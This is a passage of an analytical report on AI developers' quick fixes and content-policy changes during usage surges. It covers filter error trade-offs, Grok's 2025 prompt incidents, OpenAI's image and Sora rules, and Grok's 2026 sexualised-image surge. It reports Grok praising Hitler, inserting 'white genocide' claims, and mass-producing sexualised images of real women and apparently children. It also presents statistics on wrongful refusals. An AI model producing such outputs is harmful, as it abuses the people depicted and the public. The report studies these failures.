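Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the filter prevents. Suppose 10,000 harmful requests also arrive each day, and the filter catches 90% of them. It blocks 9,000 harmful requests and 100,000 harmless ones, or about 11 harmless requests for each harmful one. Most people would accept that ratio to block images of child abuse, but probably not to block mildly rude cartoons.

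The ratio of harmless to harmful requests blocked can change even if the filter stays the same. If the craze behind the harmful requests fades and only 100 a day remain, the filter still blocks 100,000 harmless requests but only 90 harmful ones, or more than 1,100 to one.

Wrongly blocked users also add to the queue. If 5% of the 100,000 complain, the team receives 5,000 more reports a day. In the earlier example, that would double its normal intake to 10,000, and its backlog would grow by 4,000 a day even without a surge in harm.

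The errors also affect some users more than others. A filter on words for body parts may rarely affect most users but repeatedly block someone asking about breast cancer. An average error rate of 0.1% can hide this, so the developer should test the filter on the kinds of harmless requests most likely to resemble harmful ones.

A team can measure how often a new filter makes mistakes before it blocks anyone, by having it record what it would have blocked in recent traffic. If the filter wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests, a sample of 10,000 should contain about ten mistakes. By the rule of three, finding no mistakes in 3,000 harmless requests would still be compatible with a 0.1% error rate.

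### The least review a fix should get

A quick fix can't go through the weeks of testing a new feature gets, but four checks are fast enough to do every time: approval by a second person, a short regression test, a log entry and an expiry date.

The second approver should be someone who didn't write the fix, and the release system should block any change without that approval. Problems can appear at any hour, so the company needs an approver on call at night.

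A regression test checks whether a change has broken something that used to work. It should include the prompts that revealed the problem, similar harmless prompts, and a sample of the most severe harms, and it should cover every access point the fix will reach. Even a longer test can miss problems it doesn't cover. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between actions and 100 words in final answers. Weeks of internal testing had found no decline, but broader tests later showed a 3% drop in quality (InfoQ, 2026). Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

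Detecting a small decline takes many tests. If a model completes 70% of tasks with the old prompt and 67% with the new one, an engineer needs about 3,800 tasks per prompt, with a different set for each, to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. A test of 200 tasks can reveal a severe decline but will usually miss a three-percentage-point drop, so the developer should keep testing after the fix goes live.

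The log entry should give the time, the exact change, the reason, the approver, the access points affected and how to undo it. When several changes overlap, as they did in Claude Code, engineers can compare the logged times with those of the first complaints. The log should also cover fixes to earlier fixes. One of the Claude Code bugs came from an attempt to make old sessions cheaper to resume. The change was supposed to clear the model's past reasoning once after an idle period, but cleared it on every turn.

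An expiry date means someone has to decide whether a fix is still worth its drawbacks. After two weeks, for example, the owner could renew a filter, replace it with a better classifier or remove it. The filter shouldn't switch off automatically, since the original problem might return.

The main argument against these checks is that harm continues while people carry them out. Suppose the review takes an hour, and one unreviewed fix in ten backfires, causing harm at the same rate as the original problem for 16 hours. Skipping the review then adds an average of 1.6 hours of harm per fix, while doing the review adds one hour. The review reduces harm overall if it catches more than five in eight of the bad fixes. If another hour of harm would be intolerable, the developer can switch off the affected function while it checks the fix.

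### xAI's prompt changes, 2025

xAI had an early warning about unreviewed prompts in February 2025. An employee told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation, without asking anyone else at the company. Users found the instruction in Grok's system prompt, which they could read, and xAI removed it, Fortune reported.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt for Grok's replies on X, and Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI said the change was unauthorised and had circumvented its existing code review. xAI restored the earlier prompt and promised to publish its prompts, add checks so that employees couldn't change them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

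Grok's instructions changed again over the weekend of 4 July, this time as company policy. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. The published version added that such claims had to be well substantiated. Another update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, and on 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". It repeated an antisemitic trope more than 100 times in one hour, according to a letter from members of Congress (*Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025).

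xAI noticed the replies that morning and disabled the bot after the update had been live for 16 hours. It also began blocking hate speech before Grok posted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). Its explanation came late on Friday 11 July and appears in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The update had accidentally brought back old instructions, which told Grok not to fear offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. In a hateful thread, Grok therefore became hateful too. xAI removed the old code and restructured the system.

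Ian Bicking, a software developer quoted by Willison (2025) in *10 posts tagged “xai”*, doubted that a few lines of text could be the whole cause, arguing that a prompt change wouldn't push other companies' models into Nazism. If he is right, xAI removed the trigger but not the weakness in the model. The following week, the newly released Grok 4 showed a related fault. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web, found the "MechaHitler" meme and adopted the name. xAI told it not to trust outside sources about its own identity, and later had to add "even when asked".

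The July failure also shows a limit of xAI's May promise. A rule against editing prompts without review may not cover a change to the code that selects which instructions the model receives, so reviewers need to see the complete instructions after the software assembles them. The monitoring team may also have been slow, since several hours could have passed between the late-night update and the morning, when xAI noticed the replies.

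Publishing the prompts helped only partly. Willison found that the lines xAI blamed had never appeared in its public record, which staff updated by hand. But the record let outsiders study the deliberate changes. The Decoder reported that The New York Times ran Grok with its past prompts on 41 political questions and found that xAI had pushed Grok's answers to the right. xAI was more open than most of its rivals. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google and Meta published no system prompts for their leading models.

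On 21 July the members of Congress asked xAI which checks it had introduced after May and what tests it ran before updates. Each failure spread quickly because a single change altered Grok's replies across all of X at once. Neither followed a surge in adoption.

### Zoom's feature freeze, 2020

Zoom responded to a much longer surge by stopping most product development. Daily participants in its video meetings rose from at most about 10 million in December 2019 to more than 200 million in March 2020, as lockdowns moved work and school online. In a message on 1 April, Zoom's chief executive, Eric Yuan, apologised for falling short on privacy and security. Zoom had designed the product mainly for large organisations with their own IT staff, but schools and families were now using it without that support.

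One result was "Zoombombing", in which strangers broke into meetings to disrupt them. Zoom encouraged hosts to use passwords, waiting rooms and limits on screen sharing. It also removed a LinkedIn feature, a tool that tracked whether participants were paying attention, and the Facebook software in its iPhone app, according to Arizona State University's *Zoom Update* (2020). Most of these quick fixes removed something, which is usually less likely to create a new fault than adding code.

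From 1 April, Zoom froze work on all features unrelated to privacy, safety or security for 90 days and moved its engineers to those problems. The number of users kept growing, but the freeze gave engineers time to look for existing faults and removed one source of new ones.

On 1 July Zoom (2020) reported that it had released more than 100 features during the freeze. Three security firms had examined its platform, and it had created a central record of reported bugs and a council of 36 security chiefs from other organisations. The new version had stronger encryption for free and paid accounts and a way to report disruptive users, according to UC Today. However, Zoom had missed its own deadline for the figures it had promised on requests for user data, according to TechRadar's *Zoom confirms it missed this major security milestone*.

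The list shows that Zoom did a lot of work during the freeze, but the company didn't report how many meetings strangers had disrupted before and after it, so the effect on users is harder to judge. Zoom also made more than 100 releases in 90 days, which is more than one a day. Security features can contain mistakes too, so a company releasing them at that pace still needs to review each one.

In November 2020 the FTC announced a settlement with Zoom over problems that were mostly older than the pandemic surge. It alleged that Zoom had claimed since at least 2016 to offer end-to-end encryption, which only the people in a meeting can unlock, while keeping keys that could open customers' meetings. The FTC also alleged that Zoom had left some recordings unencrypted on its servers for up to 60 days, and that in 2018 it had secretly installed software on Mac computers that bypassed a browser safeguard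 and stayed there after users deleted Zoom. Apple removed that software in July 2019.

The surge exposed many more people to Zoom's weaknesses and drew in journalists and researchers who found some of them. The settlement, which the commissioners approved by three votes to two, required a security programme, an outside assessment every two years, and a review of every software update for security flaws.

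## Changing content policy under pressure

Most quick fixes try to enforce a developer's existing rules better, but a developer can also change the rules. For two launches in 2025, OpenAI loosened its rules for ChatGPT images before the March surge began, and tightened its rules for the video app Sora 2 while people were rushing to use it. Neither case fits the common assumption that a surge makes a developer loosen its rules because millions of new users want to make more things and are annoyed by refusals.

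### The rules for ChatGPT images

OpenAI had tried to block all images of public figures in DALL·E, its earlier image generator. It released its new generator and the rules for it on 25 March 2025.

| Subject | Rule at launch | OpenAI's description |
|---|---|---|
| Adult public figures | Allowed within the general limits on violence, hate, sex and crime, unless the person opts out | More fine-grained than DALL·E's rule |
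| Changing a person's weight or ethnic features | Allowed | The old refusals implied that these traits were offensive |
| Hate symbols | Allowed in critical, educational or neutral settings, but not to praise extremists | A complete ban could prevent meaningful discussion |
| Borderline violence and mockery | Often allowed | More permissive than DALL·E's rule |
| Styles of living artists | Refused | Conservative |
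| Minors | No realistic images of public figures under 18, and no edits to realistic photographs of children | Playing it safe |

Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, defended these choices that week in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). Jang wrote that after every launch, OpenAI had discovered good uses that nobody there had imagined, including some that seemed obvious afterwards. Jang concluded that the staff of AI companies shouldn't decide what everyone else may create.

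People writing rules can picture the worst image a feature might produce, but they can't see the jokes that users never got to make. If a developer requires each small pleasure to outweigh a hypothetical disaster, it will refuse nearly everything and never learn what users lost. Jang also argued that OpenAI now had more precise tools, so it no longer had to refuse a whole subject to stop the harmful part of it.

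Jang expected some of the new rules to turn out wrong and need revision. Such revision is part of iterative deployment, in which a developer releases a feature, learns from how people use it and adjusts the rules. On this view, a revision shows that the method is working.

Suppose users ask for a million pictures of public figures a day, and 1% of those pictures would do real harm. A complete ban would block every picture, harmful or harmless. A narrower rule that catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly refuses 5% of the others would allow 940,500 harmless pictures and 1,000 harmful ones. The narrower rule is better if one harmful picture does less harm than the good done by about 940 harmless ones.

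If use grows fiftyfold, so do both numbers, and the ratio stays the same. Volume alone is therefore a poor reason to loosen or tighten such a rule. A change in what people ask for matters more. If harmful requests rise from 1% to 10% of the total, the narrower rule allows only about 86 harmless pictures for each harmful one.

Whether the trade-off is worthwhile also depends on the subject. OpenAI tested its filters with and without the chat model's own refusals. On red teamers' prompts about violence, abuse and hate, adding the refusals cut violations from 8.6% to 4.8% but raised wrongful refusals from 8.3% to 20.5%. On erotic content, violations fell from 2.9% to 2.1% and wrongful refusals rose from 8.8% to 11.6%. In both cases, wrongful refusals rose by three to four percentage points for each point by which violations fell. That might be acceptable for preventing sexual deepfakes but not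 for preventing gory cartoons.

### The case against launching first

The calculation adds up gains and losses as though they fell on the same people, but when a picture shows a real person, the user enjoys the joke while the harm falls on the person shown.

An opt-out list also makes people responsible for preventing images of themselves. They have to learn that the generator can depict them, find out how to opt out, and rely on OpenAI's filters to recognise them afterwards. Many people would not think to object until they saw a picture they hated. Soon after the launch, BGR complained that OpenAI was letting ChatGPT create deepfakes so easily.

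Jang offered an opt-out list to anyone the models could depict, preferring this to having OpenAI decide who was "important enough" for protection. That is fairer than a list of celebrities chosen by staff. But it isn't clear how the list would help a private person whom the model can't draw by name, but who may still appear in a photograph that a stranger uploads. One reader raised this under Jang's post, asking about opt-outs for "normal" figures.

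Iterative deployment also requires the developer to find out about harm. OpenAI concedes in its safety document for the generator that users may find ways to bully someone that only the victim would recognise. A picture of a woman beside a particular car could be a threat to her but look harmless to a reviewer. OpenAI directs people to report abuse through its help centre, so to learn from this kind of use it depends on reports from victims, who may not have ChatGPT accounts.

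Even a quick revision comes too late for the first people harmed. Google's fix for Buzz couldn't hide contacts from a former spouse who had already seen them, and an opt-out doesn't remove copies of a picture that has already spread.

Jang's argument is convincing for requests like making a person in a picture heavier, where a wrongful refusal can insult the user and wrongly allowing the edit usually does little harm. It is much less so for realistic pictures of named people, because those people bear the harm while OpenAI learns from its mistakes, and they never agreed to that.

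Critics also doubted that Jang's explanation was complete. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* pointed to competition from xAI, whose Grok 3 placed almost no restrictions on images, and to political pressure in the United States for less content moderation. The timing fits both this explanation and Jang's, and the article cites no internal evidence. If either pressure influenced OpenAI, it did so before the surge.

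### What changed during the image surge

The rules that OpenAI announced at launch can't have been a response to the surge, but they may have helped to cause it. They blocked the styles of living artists but allowed studio styles, which OpenAI said would let people make creative fan work. If OpenAI had blocked studio styles too, the Ghibli craze might not have happened.

Over the following days, OpenAI mainly restricted how many images people could make. There is little evidence that it changed what the images could show. The Decoder noted that ChatGPT sometimes refused Ghibli requests on copyright grounds, apparently contrary to OpenAI's policy. When Altman announced the rate limits on 27 March, he said that ChatGPT was also refusing some images it should have allowed and that OpenAI was fixing this as fast as it could.

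Such a fix lets more images through, but it brings enforcement closer to the written rule. Outsiders can't easily distinguish it from a quiet relaxation of the rule, because in either case engineers might move the threshold at which a classifier blocks a request, and users would notice only that more of their requests worked. The public record therefore doesn't show that the surge loosened OpenAI's policy, though it can't rule out small, unannounced changes.

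### Sora 2

OpenAI launched its video model Sora 2 and a social app called Sora on 30 September 2025. It was stricter about real people than it had been with ChatGPT images. It barred depictions of recognisable living public figures without their consent, and let users decide who could make videos with their "cameo", a stored version of their face and voice. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card*, the company also admitted users by invitation, restricted uploads of realistic pictures of people, blocked or limited video uploads, and applied strict thresholds to content involving minors.

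Copyrighted characters had much weaker protection. Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character*, reported on launch day that Sora could use a character unless its owner opted out. OpenAI told talent agencies and studios about the process but refused blanket opt-outs. *OpenAI’s “Sora” Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate* (2025) explains that owners had to fill in a form to block specific characters or flag particular videos. Users could put any character in a video with a one-sentence prompt, but a studio with 500 characters might have had to list every one to block them all.

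Sora users soon generated videos of copyrighted characters. *OpenAI wasn't expecting Sora's copyright drama* (Field, 2025) described days of "Nazi SpongeBob" and "criminal Pikachu". Agencies and studios warned their clients to opt out, and legal experts predicted lawsuits if OpenAI kept its opt-out policy, according to Cartoon Brew.

By 4 October OpenAI had given way. In *Sora update #1*, Altman promised owners more detailed control over their characters, "similar to the opt-in model for likeness", including the power to forbid any use. He also planned to share revenue with owners who allowed their characters to appear. Users were making far more videos than OpenAI had expected, so it needed a way to pay for them. The post said both changes would come "soon", so the announcement didn't protect any characters by itself.

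The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025) called the reversal predictable and suggested that OpenAI had staged the controversy for publicity. OpenAI certainly had reason to expect objections, since it had contacted studios beforehand and, according to Altman, had discussed the matter at length before launch. But that doesn't show that it planned the reversal. It may have hoped that most owners would accept the opt-out or like the attention.

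The next dispute was over depictions of dead people, whom the consent rule for living public figures hadn't protected. Fortune (2025) reported that by 17 October OpenAI had paused depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. after his daughter, Bernice A. King, objected to how people were using his image. In a joint statement with King's estate, OpenAI said there were free speech interests in depicting historical figures but that families should ultimately have control. An estate or authorised representative could now ask OpenAI not to use a person's likeness. Michigan Public's *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent* (2025) also mentions recreations of Fred Rogers, Tupac Shakur and Robin Williams.

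Within days OpenAI also tightened its protections for living people. After the actor Bryan Cranston appeared in Sora videos without his permission, OpenAI strengthened its filters against copying a person's voice and likeness and agreed to answer complaints "expeditiously", according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025). The rule already required consent in his case, so OpenAI was fixing its enforcement.

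| Date | Change | Direction | Pressure from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | Launch, with an opt-out for characters | | |
| By 4 October | Altman promises opt-in-style control of characters | Tighter | Studios, agencies and other owners |
| By 17 October | OpenAI pauses depictions of King and lets estates object | Tighter | King's family and estate |
| By 20 October | Stronger filters for voice and likeness | Tighter enforcement | Cranston and the entertainment industry |
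| Later | Users may upload photographs of friends and family if they declare that they have consent | Looser | No public campaign known |
| 26 April 2026 | Sora is no longer available | | Computing costs |

Stricter filters can block harmless content. A filter for famous characters, for example, may also block a parody, a film review or an original character that resembles a famous one. Altman warned that some forbidden videos would get past the new controls, but his post didn't mention that the controls might block acceptable ones, even though ChatGPT had mistakenly refused some Ghibli requests. To judge the October changes, OpenAI would have needed to count both the harmless videos its stricter filters refused and the forbidden ones they missed.

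OpenAI shut down Sora because the app used too much computing power, according to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* describes the closure as part of a cut to side projects that needed many servers. Content policy had little to do with the closure, but if OpenAI revives Sora, it will have to decide which of the successive rules to bring back.

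### Who can get a rule changed

The people who got OpenAI to change Sora's rules in October had fame, lawyers or an organisation behind them. OpenAI cracked down on videos of public figures only after an outcry from family estates and an actors' union, Fortune (2025) reported in November. By then the advocacy group Public Citizen had demanded in a letter that OpenAI withdraw Sora 2, arguing that the company had rushed it out to beat competitors. Sora stayed available for more than five months after the letter.

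Studios were in an unusually strong position. They could point to a specific character they owned, show a public video of it and threaten to sue. Their complaint was also easy to settle, because OpenAI could block a list of names. Someone who objects to realistic fake videos in general has none of these advantages.

The resulting protections were uneven. OpenAI promised the owners of cartoon characters something close to an opt-in, but the family of a dead person still had to ask for protection. A historical figure with no organised estate might have nobody to ask on their behalf. An independent illustrator whose characters were popular online might also have no representative, and could easily miss the news because OpenAI had contacted agencies and studios.

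Critics saw this as a habit of OpenAI's. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, an article from the University of Miami's law review, argues that the company's approach makes individuals and estates search the internet for misuse and ask for its removal. It also notes that some people, such as the boxer and influencer Jake Paul, welcomed the technology. Paul let the public make videos with his likeness. His choice supports asking permission first, since people who want to appear can agree to it.

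Private individuals later lost some protection. At launch, OpenAI had restricted uploads of realistic pictures of people. According to SecurityBrief UK, it then let users turn photographs of family and friends into videos if they declared that the people in them had agreed. OpenAI moderated these videos more strictly, with tighter limits on images of children, and watermarked them when users shared them. The change was sensible for someone animating an old holiday photograph, but it relied on the user's own declaration, and a person who wants to humiliate a former partner can lie about consent. OpenAI continued to block public figures unless they had made a cameo available themselves, which gave them stronger default protection than private individuals.

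A developer can check whether influence is deciding its rules by comparing how it handles similar complaints from different people. If a talent agency gets an answer in a day and a private person waits three weeks, the developer is learning mainly from agencies. Before each policy change, it could also have reviewers read a random sample of complaints from people without representatives. This would have helped in October 2025, when OpenAI was hearing a great deal from Hollywood.

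These two launches suggest an unusual link between virality and rules. Permissive launch rules gave people something exciting to make, and the results spread. In Sora's case, the publicity then mobilised people who could force a restriction. Two launches by one company can't establish a general pattern, and a surge that mainly harmed people without influence might produce no restriction.

### Pressure from rivals

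Competition can also loosen rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 covers capabilities that could cause severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The framework allows OpenAI to lower its requirements for a tracked category if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities in that category without comparable safeguards.

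It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It can then make the adjustment only if it

- judges that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the adjustment
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

The reasoning is that a safeguard prevents less harm when people can easily get the same help elsewhere. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards would stop 100 people a year from getting help with an attack, but 90 of them could get the same help from a rival's model. The safeguards then prevent 10 attempts instead of 100. Preventing 10 might still matter when each attempt could kill thousands of people, so the first condition should rule out most uses of the clause unless nearly everyone could switch.

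Requiring OpenAI to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's prevents one kind of race to the bottom. If two developers had the same clause, the one with weaker safeguards couldn't cite the other to justify lowering its requirements. But every more careful developer could still weaken its safeguards until they were just above those of the least careful one. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI published it, focusing on the statement that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements. The full conditions are stricter than that phrase suggests, though OpenAI judges whether it has met them.

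Anthropic reserved this right before OpenAI did. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, the company might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

These conditions don't cover ordinary content rules, because pictures of public figures and cartoon characters fall far below the framework's definition of severe harm. If a developer relaxed its image rules because of Grok's permissive design, such a clause wouldn't require it to confirm anything, stay more careful than xAI or tell the public. The content rules that a surge is most likely to test therefore have the weakest written protection against competitive pressure.

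A developer can also loosen its requirements by moving a risk out of its safety framework. The April 2025 framework removed persuasion from its tracked risks and left it to OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. There may be good reasons for the move, but a review of policy changes should cover the scope of the rules as well as their wording.

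Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI announced the rewrite of the framework on 18 August 2026. One reason was the Hugging Face break-in, and another was that OpenAI's Astra model appeared to be nearing the highest danger level for cyberattacks, so the pressure came from the company's own discoveries. The accompanying changes were stricter and included monitoring that added about 20% to the computing cost of the runs it covered.

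OpenAI kept using the old framework while it worked on the new one. *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, used it to classify Astra as OpenAI's first model at the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. The 2025 text required OpenAI to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. A company that rewrites such a rule just as following it becomes expensive should explain each change with particular care, even if the new version is stricter overall. OpenAI could also use the rewrite to narrow or drop the clause on rivals. On 30 November, it proposed shared safety standards for AI companies in *People must remain in control of the future*. If rivals adopted common standards, OpenAI would have less reason to keep such a clause.

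### A workable policy-change review

A review of a policy change should begin with a written reason that is specific enough to check later. "Users want it" is too vague. For ChatGPT's rule on public figures, the reason might be that the complete ban blocked satire and history lessons, and that new filters could stop most abuse without a ban. The developer can then check whether people are making satire and whether the filters work.

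The developer also needs evidence about both kinds of mistake: allowing harmful images and blocking harmless ones. Before loosening a rule, it can test the new version on recent traffic, as it would a new filter, and review only requests on which the old and new versions disagree. Suppose they disagree on 10,000 of a day's million requests, and reviewers who check a random 400 of those find that the new rule would have allowed 20 harmful images. That suggests about 500 extra harmful images a day, with a likely range of roughly 300 to 800. The other 380 requests were harmless, but the old rule blocked them.

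This test will usually underestimate the effect of loosening. Users learn what a feature refuses and stop asking for it, so requests may jump once word spreads that the rule has changed. To detect such a jump, the developer could apply the new rule to a small share of users for two weeks, then decide whether to keep it. Without a decision date, a trial tends to become permanent. Sora's opt-out policy for characters would have suited such a trial, though OpenAI would also have had to keep the trial videos out of the public feed, because a few thousand users could otherwise have exposed everyone to videos such as those of SpongeBob as a Nazi.

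Someone also has to be responsible for the decision, and that person shouldn't work for the growth team, whose success depends on how much people use the feature. The record should name a person as well as a team, because companies reorganise and a rule assigned only to a team may end up with no one responsible for it. Constantin reported, for example, that OpenAI and the Financial Times disagreed in August 2026 about whether OpenAI's preparedness team still existed.

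OpenAI's framework provides a partial model for severe risks. Proposed changes to the framework go to the Safety Advisory Group and then the leadership, just as safeguards for new models do, and the board can reverse the decision. The company documents the group's reasoning. But the leadership appoints the group's members and can act without waiting for them. Board review would be excessive for a rule on cartoon characters, but the rule's owner should at least be able to delay the change until the evidence is available.

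The record should include dissent, in the dissenters' own words and with a prediction if possible. Jang mentioned "thoughtful debates" before the image launch, and Altman described long discussions before Sora's. Neither said what the dissenters had expected. If somebody at OpenAI predicted that studios would revolt within a week, the company should have given that person's next prediction more weight. A written record could end up in a lawsuit, which may discourage some staff from objecting, but without one a company can't learn which of its doubters tend to be right.

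Loosening a rule deserves as much scrutiny as tightening one, but the timing of the review can differ. A developer should usually finish the review before loosening a rule, because it can't take back the images that result. When harm is continuing, it can tighten a rule first, if the restriction is narrow and the review follows within days. OpenAI's pause on videos of Martin Luther King Jr. fit this description, since it covered one man and could easily have been reversed. The broader policy on historical figures needed a full review, in which OpenAI should have asked who would speak for people without estates and how many history teachers' requests the new filters would block.

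Changes to a classifier's threshold need the same review as changes to the written policy if they noticeably alter what users can make. Otherwise a team could loosen the policy in practice without changing its text.

Altman told Sora's users to expect "a very high rate of change", and a developer working at that speed may find this process too slow. But most changes are small, and for those the record could be half a page and the test could take an afternoon. The record would also help if Sora returns, because the new team could read why OpenAI abandoned its first rule on characters within four days.

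## Restricting, pausing or withdrawing a feature

If stricter rules and better filters don't stop a harm quickly enough, a developer can make the feature less available. The five main options are listed here roughly from mildest to strongest.

| Choice | What users lose | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block one use | One kind of request, such as edits to photographs of children | Software can recognise the harmful use reliably | Similar requests may get through |
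| Limit to some users | The whole feature, for everyone outside the group | People outside the group cause most of the harm | People inside it can carry on |
| Close one access point | The feature in one place, such as public replies | That place makes the harm worse | Users may move to another access point |
| Pause | The whole feature, or one function of it, until a fix is ready | The harm is severe and nothing narrower is ready | Harmless uses stop too |
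| Withdraw | The feature or function, for good | The harm comes from what the feature is designed to do | Users lose all its benefits |

### Choosing how far to go

The more severe a harm is, the more harmless use is worth giving up to stop it. British law applies a similar test to blocking websites. According to Ofcom (2026), the UK's communications regulator, a court can have a site blocked only where this is "appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm" to people in the UK. A developer can likewise ask whether the harm is significant and whether a milder measure would prevent it.

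A developer can restore a paused feature within hours but can't recall a picture that thousands of people have copied. This difference is a reason to pause first and investigate afterwards when the evidence is unclear. The reason is weaker when the developer can undo the harm, for example by refunding a mistaken charge.

The right response also depends on whether the people harmed are users. A warning or an opt-in may be enough if a feature mainly puts its own users at risk, but neither protects a non-user whose photograph a stranger has altered with the feature.

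The developer also has to consider how long a tested fix will take. Let *h* be the number of harmful outputs a day, *b* the number of harmless ones, and *w* the number of harmless outputs worth giving up to prevent one harmful output. Over a repair lasting *T* days, leaving the feature open costs *whT* and pausing it costs *bT*. Pausing is therefore better when

*wh* > *b*.

The harm from leaving a feature running and the loss from pausing it both grow in proportion to the length of the repair, so a slow repair is not in itself a reason to leave a harmful feature running. But it does strengthen the case for a narrower restriction than a pause, because a loss that hardly matters for a day can ruin a small business if it lasts for months. A narrow block also takes time to build and test, so the developer may do best to pause the whole feature at once and reopen most of it when the block works.

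### Grok's image editing, day by day

A new button for editing pictures with Grok appeared on X on 29 December 2025, according to The Independent. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Users then flooded Grok with requests to undress women and children in real photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly.

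Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from 31 December to 8 January, 14 times the 311,762 it posted in the previous nine days. The button was already there on the last two of those nine days, 29 and 30 December, yet Grok posted fewer images in all nine than on an average day of the surge. Musk's posts therefore look like a stronger trigger than the button.

By 2 January xAI had been silent for days, according to Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026). An apology was circulating under Grok's name, but a user had asked the chatbot to generate it. The next day, Fatimah's *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (2026) quoted another Grok post, which referred to "lapses in safeguards" and promised an urgent fix. A model writes the posts on Grok's account, so readers couldn't tell whether anyone at xAI had approved the promise.

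On Monday 5 January Ofcom contacted X and gave it until Friday to explain how it was protecting people in the UK. On Tuesday X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that a four-day surge in traffic had brought the highest engagement in X's history. He did not mention the images. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post article, that Musk wrote that month that heavy use was slowing Grok down and more computers were coming online. In public, at least, the company's leaders treated the surge as a success that needed more capacity.

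X put the responsibility on users in its reply to the press. TechSpot reported that a spokesperson said anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. X said it removed such content and permanently suspended accounts. Those penalties may deter some people, but X can apply them only after Grok has made and posted the picture.

X made its first restriction at the end of that week, limiting Grok's image-making on X to paying users. Conger and colleagues date the change to 8 January and The Independent to 9 January, possibly because of the time difference between California and London. The Grok app and website stayed open to non-paying users. Liz Kendall, the UK's technology secretary, called it "totally unacceptable" to allow such images for people willing to pay, in a statement reproduced in NEN's *Ofcom launches investigation into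 X over Grok sexualised imagery*.

On 14 January X announced a technical block to stop anyone from using Grok's account on X to make images of real people in revealing clothing. The block applied to subscribers too, and image-making on X stayed limited to them, according to Sky News. X had limited image-making to subscribers before it blocked the harmful use. That order makes sense if the broader restriction is quicker to build, but this one left the harmful use open to everyone who paid.

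The block had gaps. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) cites reports that the block covered the Grok account's public posts but not a separate Grok assistant inside X, and that it depended on the user's country. On the morning of 15 January, people in the UK, France and Belgium could reportedly still make images of real people in swimwear. xAI also promised to block such images in the Grok app wherever they were illegal. Siddiqui and colleagues found that US users could still make them in the app, but this may not have broken the promise, which depended on local law.

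### How many images were there?

The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit that studies online abuse, each published estimates on 22 January. The research group AI Forensics had published a smaller count on 5 January, in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026).

| | The New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate | AI Forensics |
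|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January | Before 5 January |
| All images by Grok | More than 4.4 million | About 4.6 million | Not estimated |
| Images examined | 525,000, posted 1 to 7 January | Random sample of 20,000 | More than 20,000 |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children | People in minimal attire |
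| Share | At least 41% | 65% | 53% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | About 3 million | Not estimated |

The Times used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, and reporters checked a selection by hand. Its estimate was deliberately conservative. The center also used AI to help sort its sample, and found 12,995 sexualised images among the 20,000, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. It counted images of anyone in a sexual position, in underwear or swimwear, or covered in a fluid meant to look sexual. A picture like Musk's would fit the center's definition but not the Times's.

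Different definitions could therefore explain much of the gap between 1.8 million and 3 million. The AI Forensics count supports the lower figure for women. In that count, 81% of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women, and 81% of 53% is about 43%, close to the Times's 41%.

The center's sample contained 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children. Scaled up to the whole period, that is about 23,000 images, or one every 41 seconds. Because the sample had only 101 cases, the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 through sampling error alone. The estimate of 3 million for all sexualised images has a margin of about 30,000 either way, so the choice of definition affects it much more than sampling error does.

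Neither method, as described, checked whether the person in a picture had consented. Some people may have asked for pictures of themselves, so the totals estimate the number of sexualised images rather than the number of victims. Musk sued the center in 2023 over its research on hate speech at X. A court dismissed the suit, and an appeal was pending in January.

### What the restrictions changed

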